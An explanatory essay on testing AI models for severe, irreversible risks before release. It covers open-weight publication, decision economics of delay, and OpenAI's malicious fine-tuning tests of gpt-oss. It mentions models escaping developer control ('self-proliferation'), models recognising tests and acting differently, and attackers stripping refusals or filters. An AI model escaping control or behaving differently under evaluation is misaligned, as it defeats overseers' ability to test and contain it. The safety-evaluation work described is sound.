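# Testing AI models for irreversible risks before release, and how it differs from capability benchmarking

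## Benchmarks, danger tests and releases that cannot be undone

Pre-release testing for irreversible risks is meant to find out whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm. The developer does it before taking a step that cannot be undone, such as putting the model on the internet for anyone to download. Developers also run more ordinary tests of how good a model is, such as how many exam questions it answers, how much working code it writes and whether it beats last year's model. The two kinds of testing share many tools and sometimes the same questions, so it is easy to mistake a result from one for an answer to the other.

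### Weights and access

A language model or an image generator is a large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Training sets the weights, and for the leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines. They can also train it further on data they choose, which is called fine-tuning and costs very little by comparison.

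Developers choose how much of a model to share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes seven levels of access. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next three, customers can use it through an app, use it through a programming interface (API), or fine-tune it while it stays on the developer's servers. At the last three, anyone can download the weights, but the levels differ in how much of the training data and code is released and how strict the licence is.

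For irreversibility, the important division is between offering a fine-tuning service and letting people download the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) marks the same division on its spectrum. While the developer hosts the model, it can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban accounts, change the model or withdraw it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sensibly qualifies this with "in theory", since a developer has to notice misuse before it can block anyone. The developer loses those controls with an open-weight release. A licence may forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

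There are still good reasons to publish weights. Bengio and colleagues mention that it gives access to researchers who could never afford to train such a model, allows adaptation to minority languages, and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. They think these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous, but it is hard to know which models are that weak.

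### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is often the share of correct answers, and people use it to compare models on the same tasks.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give substantial help in causing severe harm. The framework comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper defines extreme risks as those with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order. It lists nine dangerous capabilities. Some are offensive, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to build a weapon. Others would mainly help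 a model escape human control, such as "self-proliferation", the ability to break out of the developer's systems and pay for its own computing elsewhere.

The early tests did not look much like exams. In "Make-me-say", a game under development at Google DeepMind, a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The evaluation group ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

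Shevlane and colleagues also distinguished what a model can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity), which a single score can easily blur. They used the term "alignment evaluations" for tests of whether a model would apply its capabilities harmfully. A model that refuses every request for a nerve-agent recipe has a low propensity to supply one, but it may still be able to produce one. Propensity matters a great deal when a model acts by itself, and also on a hosted service, where the refusals stay in place. It matters much less once a malicious user has a copy of the model and can train the refusals away.

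As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developer never intended. They do allow for deploying such a model behind very strong controls. The assumption of misuse looks rather pessimistic for a hosted service, where filters and monitoring limit what users can do with the model. Published weights have no comparable safeguards, so assuming misuse is close to predicting what at least one downloader will try.

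### Irreversible steps and irreversible harms

In this field, "irreversible" can describe a step the developer takes or a harm that results from a model's use, and either can occur without the other. Publishing weights is an irreversible step because the developer cannot get the copies back, even if nobody ever uses them to cause harm. A pandemic is an irreversible harm, and someone could start one with help from a hosted model. The developer could switch that model off at any time, but doing so after the pandemic had started would not undo the deaths.

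So hosted models still need testing for catastrophic misuse, because hosting only limits how often the misuse can be repeated. Suppose a user finds a way past a hosted model's refusals and the developer notices ten days later. The developer can ban the account, repair the weakness and, if necessary, take the model down, so the next person who tries the trick will probably fail. With a published model, the trick works for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. In their framework, if a published model later turns out to belong in the highest risk class, the only remaining response is for everyone else to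 adapt.

Publishing weights is the plainest route to permanence. There are at least four others, and in each case something can still be withdrawn:

- Published weights: the developer can stop the downloads and ask hosting sites to delete their copies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, this still slows the spread, and a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. Copies on private disks stay where they are.
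- Stolen weights: the developer keeps full control of its own service and has none over the thief's copy. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case.
- Copying through outputs: an outsider puts a great many questions to a hosted model and trains another model on the answers. The developer can ban the accounts and so halt further copying, but the imitation belongs to whoever made it.
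- A dangerous discovery made public: the publisher can take the page down and hold back details it has not yet released. It cannot make readers forget. Even the bare result may be enough, and Shevlane and colleagues recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.
- An agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or sending messages) acting outside its developer's reach: the developer can shut down the model on its own servers and cancel its passwords. Messages already sent stay sent, and so would any copy of itself that the agent had set running on someone else's machines.

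A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, or a finding, until testing is finished. Theft, copying and escape can happen at a time the developer doesn't choose, so to guard against them, the tests have to come before the model is exposed to thieves, customers or the open internet. That may be well before any launch.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-documented case of a failed withdrawal is Stable Diffusion 1.0, an image generator that Stability AI released with open weights in August 2022. The company's precautions included a licence, a user agreement, a round of beta testing and a filter to block sexual images. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), none of these was a substantial barrier. Nobody could enforce the usage terms, anyone who had downloaded the system could easily disable the filter, and the beta testing reportedly did not include attempts to make intimate images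 of people without their consent. DreamBooth, a technique that adapts such a model to a particular subject from three to five reference pictures, appeared a month after the release.

Version 1.5 appeared the same year on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, on a page kept by another company, Runway ML. In December 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which reported many hundreds of known child abuse images in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the Stable Diffusion 1.x models. The nonprofit that maintained the dataset took it down at once and released a cleaned version eight months later. Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution.

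Runway removed its page that same week in August 2024, about two years after the model came out. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the removal came days after a researcher asked the company why the model was still public. Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of code that nobody was maintaining, so the case does not show a company admitting a mistake. The takedown did not make the model unavailable. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, another page on the same site, offers a re-upload described as "hash-identical" to Runway's file, meaning that short fingerprints computed from the two files match and the files are therefore the same. That page was still online in June 2026.

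*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) puts the combined downloads of version 1.5 and a later model, Stable Diffusion XL, at 5 million a month. It does not give separate figures, and a download is not evidence of misuse. Comfy-Org, for example, says it keeps the version 1.5 file for purposes such as testing old software. Still, a withdrawn product does not usually remain this widely distributed. At the end of 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cited version 1.5 as a warning to developers of open-weight language models because it "still circulates widely".

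Language models spread in much the same way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) studies versions whose makers deliberately removed the safety training, and finds that other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average. The number varies widely, and one commercially commissioned model led to 73 re-uploads on Hugging Face. Deleting an original does little to stop the spread once these copies exist.

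Before August 2022, Stability AI needed to know what its model could produce with the filter off and a few photographs of a real person added. A benchmark of picture quality would not have helped with this, however carefully the staff ran it.

### The two kinds of test side by side

The table describes pure types. Plenty of real evaluations sit somewhere between the columns.

| | Capability benchmark | Danger test before an irreversible step |
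|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How well does the model usually do on these tasks? | What is the worst that anyone could do with it? |
| Version of the model tested | The model as customers will use it, or in the settings that score best | The model with its safeguards removed and, before a download, altered as an attacker could alter it |
| Statistic reported | An average, often the share of correct answers | The most that testers could get out of the model, with an account of how hard they tried |
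| Costlier error | Neither by much; the next run corrects it | Missing a dangerous capability (a false alarm costs delay and lost benefits) |
| Time horizon | The day of the test | As long as copies exist, including tools that nobody has built yet |
| Comparison | Other models, or human scores | What the same person could do with the models and tools already available |
| What follows from the result | A ranking, a purchase, a research priority | Release, more protection, restricted access or no release |

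The row on the version tested is probably the most important. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through further training, rather than by how well it behaves at release. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured level than a hosted one. The time horizon is less intuitive. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. The weights had not changed, so a test at launch would have missed the gain.

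In an invented example, a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly on a biology benchmark, a score of 80%. With 200 questions, the sampling error is about 5.5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. As a benchmark result, this is good enough for the developer to be fairly sure that the model beats a predecessor that scored 65%.

Suppose the model refused 25 of the 40 questions it missed, because the subject sounded dangerous, and got the other 15 wrong. It attempted 175 questions and answered 160 correctly, or about 91%. If it would do equally well on the questions it refused, a copy trained not to refuse would score about 91% on the whole benchmark without learning any more biology.

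For a hosted launch, a score of 80% fairly describes what an ordinary customer gets. The developer still doesn't know how easily a determined user could get the model to drop its refusals, how soon staff would notice someone using it for a weapons project, or whether its textbook answers would be useful in a laboratory. The developer can learn some of this from its logs after the launch and adjust.

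For a model released for download, 80% is the wrong number, and 91% is a guess at where an attacker would start. The attacker might train the model further on specialist papers, connect it to a literature search, or generate fifty answers and keep the best. The developer also needs to know whether a model that anyone can already download does as well, because then this release may add little risk. After release, the developer will have no logs of how people use the model and no way to stop misuse.

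The score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that does well on exam questions may not help an untrained person whose cell cultures keep dying. Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged", with systems that manage difficult tasks but fail at easier ones. This unevenness is a reason not to infer danger from a high score alone, or safety from a low one.

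### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are still useful. A computer can run most of them overnight for little money, and another team can repeat the run to check the result. They also make models comparable across companies and years, which custom danger tests rarely do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one scale, and Bengio and colleagues used such scores to estimate in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If testers find a worrying capability in a closed model, that gap gives a rough idea of how long it will be before a model with a similar capability is free to download.

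Evaluators therefore routinely borrow from benchmarks when they design danger tests. Shevlane and colleagues wanted dangerous-capability evaluations to span a wide range of difficulty and, where practical, to yield a number, so that researchers could see models approaching a danger threshold before they crossed it. A set of hard virology questions can be used both as a benchmark to rank models and as a danger test. For the danger test, evaluators run the questions with the model's refusals removed, try several ways of prompting, and judge the model by its best result.

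Danger tests that reuse benchmark questions inherit the benchmarks' weaknesses. Once most models score near the top, a benchmark no longer tells them apart. This is a more serious problem for a danger test, because the questions can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. Questions that leak onto the internet end up in training data, which is why Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some private. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. A benchmark is probably most useful as a cheap first screen. If a model fails easy biology questions even with its refusals removed, the developer has some reason to give lower priority to the slow, expensive tests with experts and human volunteers. If it passes, those tests should come next.

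## How irreversibility changes the decision to release

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights could multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and release the model if the total is above zero. This expected-value calculation works well for reversible decisions. It can give the wrong answer when the developer cannot undo the release and will soon learn more, because it compares releasing now with never releasing and leaves out releasing later.

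### Forests, roads and quasi-option value

Economists first worked out how irreversibility changes a decision by studying land use. The best-known paper is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). As Sunstein (2008) recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Arrow and Fisher imagined authorities choosing between preserving a virgin redwood forest for recreation and opening it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing what either was worth. If the authorities preserve the forest, they can still log it when they learn that the timber is worth more, but if they log it, they cannot restore it when they learn that people valued the forest more. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should lower their estimate of logging's benefits to account for losing the option to preserve the forest.

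Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

Arrow and Fisher's name for the missing item is quasi-option value: the extra value of keeping a choice open while information is on its way. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for two periods. If R is the later payoff from going ahead and K is the later payoff from holding back, then

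quasi-option value = E[max(R, K)] − max(E[R], E[K])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the truth and then picks the better action. In the second, the decision-maker picks whichever action looks better on average and sticks with it. The first term can never be smaller, since someone who learns the truth is free to ignore it.

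The value of information, a more general idea than quasi-option value, is the amount by which learning something before a decision raises the decision's expected value. It is zero if nothing the decision-maker could learn would change the decision. Fisher treats quasi-option value as a conditional form of it that exists only for someone who has not yet acted. A developer that has already published a model's weights may still learn that the model is dangerous, but it can no longer use that knowledge to keep the weights private.

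There is some reason to trust the idea outside forestry. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher accepted that it might apply more widely. The theory is also simplest for all-or-nothing choices. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some of his conclusions needed changing when planners could develop land by degrees. Publishing weights is close to all or nothing, so it fits the simple case better than most land development does.

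### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can publish the weights now or one period later, say six months. The numbers here are invented and could be in millions of dollars of benefit to society. The published model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 3% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it now or later causes harm of 400. A one-period test will show for certain whether it is dangerous.

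| Choice | If the model is safe (97%) | If it is dangerous (3%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | 20 − 400 = −380 | 8 |
| Wait, test, release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Wait, then release regardless | 10 | 10 − 400 = −390 | −2 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is worth 20 − 12 = 8, because 3% of 400 is 12. This is above zero, so a developer that only compared it with never releasing would release the model. Waiting for the test is worth 0.97 × 10 = 9.7. Waiting halves the benefit from 20 to 10, but it is still the better choice because the developer never releases a dangerous model.

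The row for waiting and then releasing regardless is the worst of the four. An OECD chapter on quasi-option value points out that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. A developer that holds a model back for six months to be careful, and learns nothing, has lost six months. The same row describes a developer that runs an excellent test but has promised customers a launch date and will release the model whatever the result. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 paper on how firms adopt AI, repeats an older warning that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if a meaningful choice remains at the later date.

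By Fisher's formula, the quasi-option value here is 9.7. A developer that waits can expect 9.7 with the test, but without it could do no better than never releasing, which is worth 0. Waiting is worth only 1.7 more than releasing now, however, because the developer gives up the 8 it could have had from an immediate release. Economists have argued about this distinction. Fisher held that quasi-option value was the same as the value of postponing an investment in finance. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* rejects his proof and splits the financial measure into the value of new information and the value of postponement itself. The split makes sense on these numbers, and the developer should base its decision on the 1.7, which is also the most it should pay for the test. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*,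 argued that investors should commit only when deferring costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

The result depends heavily on the 3% chance of danger. At 2%, releasing now would be worth 12 and waiting 9.8, so the developer should release now. The two choices are worth the same at about 2.6%. At 10%, releasing now would be worth −20 and waiting 9. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within half a percentage point for a new AI model, so the example helps explain how the parts of the decision fit together but is a poor guide to what any particular developer should do.

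### When the developer can take the model back

Now suppose the developer offers the model on its own servers. If the model is dangerous, the developer finds out by the end of the first period and withdraws it, which limits the harm to 40. Releasing now is worth 20 if the model is safe and 10 − 40 = −30 if it is dangerous. The average is 0.97 × 20 − 0.03 × 30 = 18.5, well above the 9.7 from waiting. The model is as likely to be dangerous as before, but the developer should launch at once because it can withdraw the model if the launch reveals a danger.

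This depends on the harm being limited when the developer steps in, which would not be the case in a pandemic. If the harm is already 400 by the end of the first period, the hosted launch is worth 19.4 − 11.7 = 7.7, and waiting is again the better choice. With these numbers, waiting is better once the harm done before withdrawal exceeds about 333. So a developer can reasonably skip a long test for a hosted model that might write spam, but should probably not skip it for one that might help design a pathogen.

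### Where the information comes from

The forest example assumes that the authorities learn more just by waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning", because the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Whether this assumption holds for AI is open to dispute, and two economic models reach different conclusions largely because they differ on this point.

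Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a powerful new technology one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors may then be unable to switch back. People become more confident that no disaster will occur as time passes without one, regardless of how many sectors have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Their planner is neutral about risk, so the caution comes entirely from the possibility that sectors will be unable to switch back.

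In the main model of Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, harm can only be discovered through use, and the more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely they are to notice it. If they can reverse adoption, this is a reason to adopt faster. For example, AI might bring a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, harm of 10 per period, with the second period counting for 90% as much as the first. Full adoption is then better than none if the chance of harm is below about 17% (calculated from his payoff formula, because the threshold printed in the 2024 draft has a sign error). If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only up to about 5.5%. Above that, a planner who is still fairly optimistic should adopt partially, and a somewhat pessimistic one may also want a little adoption to find out whether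 AI is harmful.

Gans is right that some harms will not show up in a laboratory. He mentions the effects of AI on students' motivation, which depend on how millions of people respond. But his irreversible case does not fit published weights very well. In his model, a planner who adopts a little and discovers harm can keep adoption at that low level. A developer who releases weights to a few people cannot count on the number staying small, because each of them can pass on a copy. The developer can learn much of the same from a hosted launch, which it can reverse.

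Learning about the most severe misuse after release also means waiting for someone to attempt it. Testers can learn a good deal about whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a virus without anyone releasing the virus. The assumption that information can come before the model's release therefore seems much more reasonable here than it does for classrooms, and the case for delaying release is stronger.

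### How accurate the test has to be

No real test is perfect. Suppose the developer's test detects 90% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. If the developer waits and then releases only after a clean result, there are two ways it can end up publishing:

- The model is safe and passes: 0.97 × 0.90 × 10 = 8.73.
- The model is dangerous and passes anyway: 0.03 × 0.10 × −390 = −1.17.

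The total is about 7.6, less than the 8 from releasing now, so a test that is right nine times out of ten does not justify a whole period's delay here. With 95% detection and 5% false alarms, the same calculation gives 9.22 − 0.59, or about 8.6, so waiting is better. If the two error rates are equal, waiting is better only when both are below about 8%.

In this example, false alarms reduce the value of waiting almost as much as misses do. Each percentage point added to the false alarm rate lowers that value by about 0.10, and each point added to the miss rate lowers it by about 0.12. A missed dangerous model causes a loss of 390 and a false alarm a loss of only 10, but the model is about 32 times as likely to be safe as dangerous, so false alarms have far more chances to happen. With the weaker test, nearly four alarms in five would be false.

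This near-balance disappears when the possible harm is larger. If the harm from a dangerous release is 4,000 instead of 400, releasing now is worth −100. After a pass on the weaker test, there is still a 0.34% chance that the model is dangerous. The expected harm is then about 13.7, more than the benefit of 10, so the developer should keep the weights private whether the model passes or fails, and the test's information has no value. After a pass on the better test, the chance of danger is about 0.16%, which is low enough for the developer to release. The more severe the possible harm, the lower a test's miss rate must be for a pass to justify release.

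### If a rival will release anyway

Developers often object that holding back achieves nothing, because a competitor will soon publish an equivalent model. This is partly right, and it can reverse the decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival releases an equally capable and equally dangerous model at the start of the first period, whatever the developer does. The developer should then count only the harm its own release adds (its marginal risk). Half the time the harm would have happened anyway, so the expected harm from releasing falls from 12 to 6. Releasing now is worth 20 − 6 = 14, against 9.7 for waiting. Even a 15% chance of such a rival would make releasing now the better choice.

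But this calculation assumes that a rival's model would duplicate the harm and none of the benefit. If the two models are equivalent, the researchers and small companies who wanted the first can use the second. The expected benefit of releasing now then also halves, to 10, and the value of releasing now is 10 − 6 = 4. The value of waiting halves too, to 4.85, so waiting is better. Any probability of a rival model short of certainty shrinks both values in the same proportion, which makes the difference between them smaller but doesn't change which is higher.

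The objection therefore depends on whose benefit the developer is counting. A company may lose most of its revenue and reputation to a rival that launches first, so it benefits from going first. For everyone else, much of that benefit just moves from one firm to another. In a related result, Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that firms in general adopt a risky technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

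The objection that a rival will release a model anyway can be reasonable. The rival's model may be as useful to attackers but less useful to everyone else, for instance because it handles fewer languages. It may also come out a year later, in which case holding back prevents harm only for that year. A developer has to estimate how long withholding its own model would delay other people, and which people, rather than assume that a rival will release tomorrow.

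### Delay has irreversible costs too

Sunstein mainly objects that people consider irreversibility on only one side of a decision. Time passes in one direction, so in a sense every loss is permanent. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody can use that oil during those years. Action against one risk can also create another. Countries that burn less coal may build more nuclear plants, and they can't recover the money they spend on new equipment even if the original danger turns out to be small. In an article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein concludes that taking precautions against every risk would rule out every option, including doing nothing.

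This applies to AI releases too. A model held back for six months might have helped doctors with no access to another model, or helped programmers find a security hole before criminals did. For some of the people who miss out, later help will come too late. The worked example already counts the loss of the first period's benefit against waiting, but it assumes that the delay does no other harm. If the delay also causes lasting damage worth 2, waiting is worth 7.7 and the developer should release.

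The precautionary reply is that a developer that has waited six months can still publish the weights and stop the losses from delay, but one that has published them cannot undo the release. Sunstein accepts the economic form of this argument. He supports what he calls an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators pay extra to keep their choices open, with the amount depending on the details. On climate change, he thinks the permanent losses from warming justify the permanent costs of cutting emissions.

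Legal versions of the precautionary principle also tend to be less absolute than the one he attacks. The Rio Declaration of 1992 tells governments not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. A French law of 1995, which Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote, calls for measures "at an acceptable cost". Neither would require a developer to wait indefinitely for a perfect test.

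Acemoglu and Lensman add a less obvious reason to delay. In their model, the damage a technology can do grows with its capabilities, and when that damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Most of the benefit from a fast-improving technology lies in the future, so a short delay loses little of it, while a disaster would do more damage. This argument probably overstates the case for holding back any single AI model, which may be obsolete in a year. A delay of one period then loses a large share of the model's total benefit, as in the worked example.

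Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversible, which the arithmetic does not capture. People who mourn an extinct species mean that something unique is gone, and that this loss is different in kind from losing money. A developer that assigns 400 to a mass poisoning and 10 to six months of better software has made a moral judgement by putting them on one scale. The developer can use the sum to work out what follows from that judgement, but people who reject the scale have no reason to accept the result.

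### What the test has to deliver

To use a test in this decision, the developer needs to know how often it misses a dangerous model and how often it flags a safe one. Benchmark results usually don't include either rate. Suppose a model ranks third out of twenty on a set of virology questions. Even if the ranking is accurate, the developer can't use it in the decision without knowing how many models that rank third are dangerous and how many dangerous models rank tenth.

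A developer can turn the benchmark into a danger test by choosing a score above which it will not release a model, then estimating how many dangerous models fall below that score and how many safe ones fall above it. Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous models but also stops more safe ones, so the right cut-off depends on how much would be lost through each kind of error. In the original example, a cautious cut-off that missed 1% of dangerous models but flagged 20% of safe ones would make waiting worth about 7.6, so the developer would do better to release without the test. If the harm were 4,000, the same cut-off would be a good one.

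Speed also matters, and benchmarks have an advantage there. If the weaker test, with 90% detection and 10% false alarms, takes half a period instead of a whole one, a safe model that passes brings 15 instead of 10. Waiting is then worth about 11.9, compared with 9.7 for a perfect test that takes twice as long. If the developer follows up each alarm with the perfect test, which takes another whole period, it can still release the safe models that the quick test stopped. Each of those brings 5 in the remaining half period, raising the value of waiting to about 12.4. A quick test followed by a slow one can therefore beat either alone, provided the quick test rarely misses an unsafe model.

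If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, it needs to know the test's false-positive and false-negative rates for versions of the model that an attacker could create by altering it. A test might catch 95% of the models that are dangerous as published, but far fewer of those that become dangerous only after further training.

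## Testing the model as an attacker could modify it

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model with open weights. On long-form questions about creating a biological weapon, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while a copy that OpenAI had trained further beat the approximate expert score of 20% (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The zero is accurate for the released model, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

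Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do. It can involve better prompts, tools such as a web browser, more computing time for each question, or further training. It also means removing the model's refusals, which lower some scores much more than others. Most of OpenAI's biology tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and the released model usually answered those. It refused in large numbers only on the weapons questions, and it never refused on the hacking tests. So a developer has to remove the refusals and run the tests again, because adding a few points to every score wouldn't correct for them.

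### Before and after safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues recommend that developers test leading models both without and with their safeguards. The "pre-mitigation" version refuses nothing, while the "post-mitigation" version has its trained refusals and, on a hosted service, any filters on requests and answers. Developers often train refusals in along with everything else, so no version without them exists and the developer has to make a "helpful-only" copy for the tests.

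Tests without safeguards show what someone could do after getting past all of them. On a hosted service, an attacker might do that by writing a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak), misusing the developer's fine-tuning service, or stealing the weights. If the weights are published, the attacker can do it with some extra training. Tests with safeguards in place show how well they work on a hosted service and whether they make the model less useful for harmless tasks. These tests give only a lower limit on the possible harm, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

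Bowen and colleagues work out what the two results together suggest:

| | The safeguarded model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without safeguards find no dangerous capability | Probably safe to host or to publish | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| Tests without safeguards find a dangerous capability | Perhaps safe to host with restrictions, but not to publish | Not safe to release in any form yet |

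A developer that wants to publish a model's weights should mainly care which row the model is in. A high refusal rate doesn't show this, because models in either row can have one.

This scheme is incomplete for open-weight models, because an attacker could both remove the model's refusals and train it further in the dangerous subject. A helpful-only model, which answers every request, reflects only the first change. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore needs to test a copy that its own staff have made as dangerous as they can.

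In early 2025, few companies tested their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't state how often it still refused. Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although its cloud customers could fine-tune the model on any data they liked. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. Meta's description may be the most misleading of these faults, because readers will mistake the score for a worst case. Outside evaluators mostly tested the safeguarded versions, perhaps because companies gave them nothing else.

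### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Testers can train a model further to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, a method Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute considers such tests "a crucial step" for open-weight releases, and Tse and colleagues consider them necessary, but developers have rarely reported doing them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with known reports of pre-release fine-tuning tests of this kind.

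OpenAI assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning (training models by trial and reward), can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. It also assumes the attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit makes sense, because an attacker who could do that would have little use for OpenAI's weights.

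However, the limit must depend on skill as well as money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $4 an hour, that costs about $8.4 million, itself a seven-figure sum. The assumption is still reasonable because the attacker would also have to pay for data, failed attempts and experienced staff. But the gap between altering such a model and building one is smaller than it first appears.

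OpenAI's staff simulated this attacker using the company's own training system, which was probably better than what most real attackers would have. They first trained the model not to refuse requests. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general science questions. Next, they trained one copy in biology, with a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, on hacking exercises. They kept the altered weights private.

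OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, using a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests. It had already judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High as well. To estimate how much danger the release would add, OpenAI also compared it in biology with three models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. This kind of comparison has its own difficulties.

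### Biology results

The biology copy improved substantially on many tests during training. These are its results on OpenAI's four main ones, as Wallace and colleagues describe them:

| Test | Human score | Altered gpt-oss compared with humans | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
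| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Lower | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% (experts) | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (an expert at the 80th percentile) | Lower | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The altered model thus scored below o3 on three of the four tests. In the model card, OpenAI puts o3 ahead on the practical know-how test as well. The small difference between the two sets of results may arise because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the released version.

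SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more automated tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and manually tried to get dangerous help from it. SecureBio concluded that the model was still behind o3 in reliability and depth.

The altered gpt-oss was good at answering written questions but poor at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI had aimed some of the training at this weakness because finding errors in protocols was the skill furthest below expert level in early tests. This training did not close the gap. Asking many copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer did not help either.

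Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with much less than the assumed budget of a million dollars might get most of it too. OpenAI did not report how scores rise with spending, so the study can't show how much less would be enough.

### Cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player has to break into a program or decipher a file to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 of them and gave it a browser that blocked sites with published solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges back for the final test. The copy scored slightly higher on these than the original gpt-oss, a difference within the margin of error, and 3 percentage points lower than o3.

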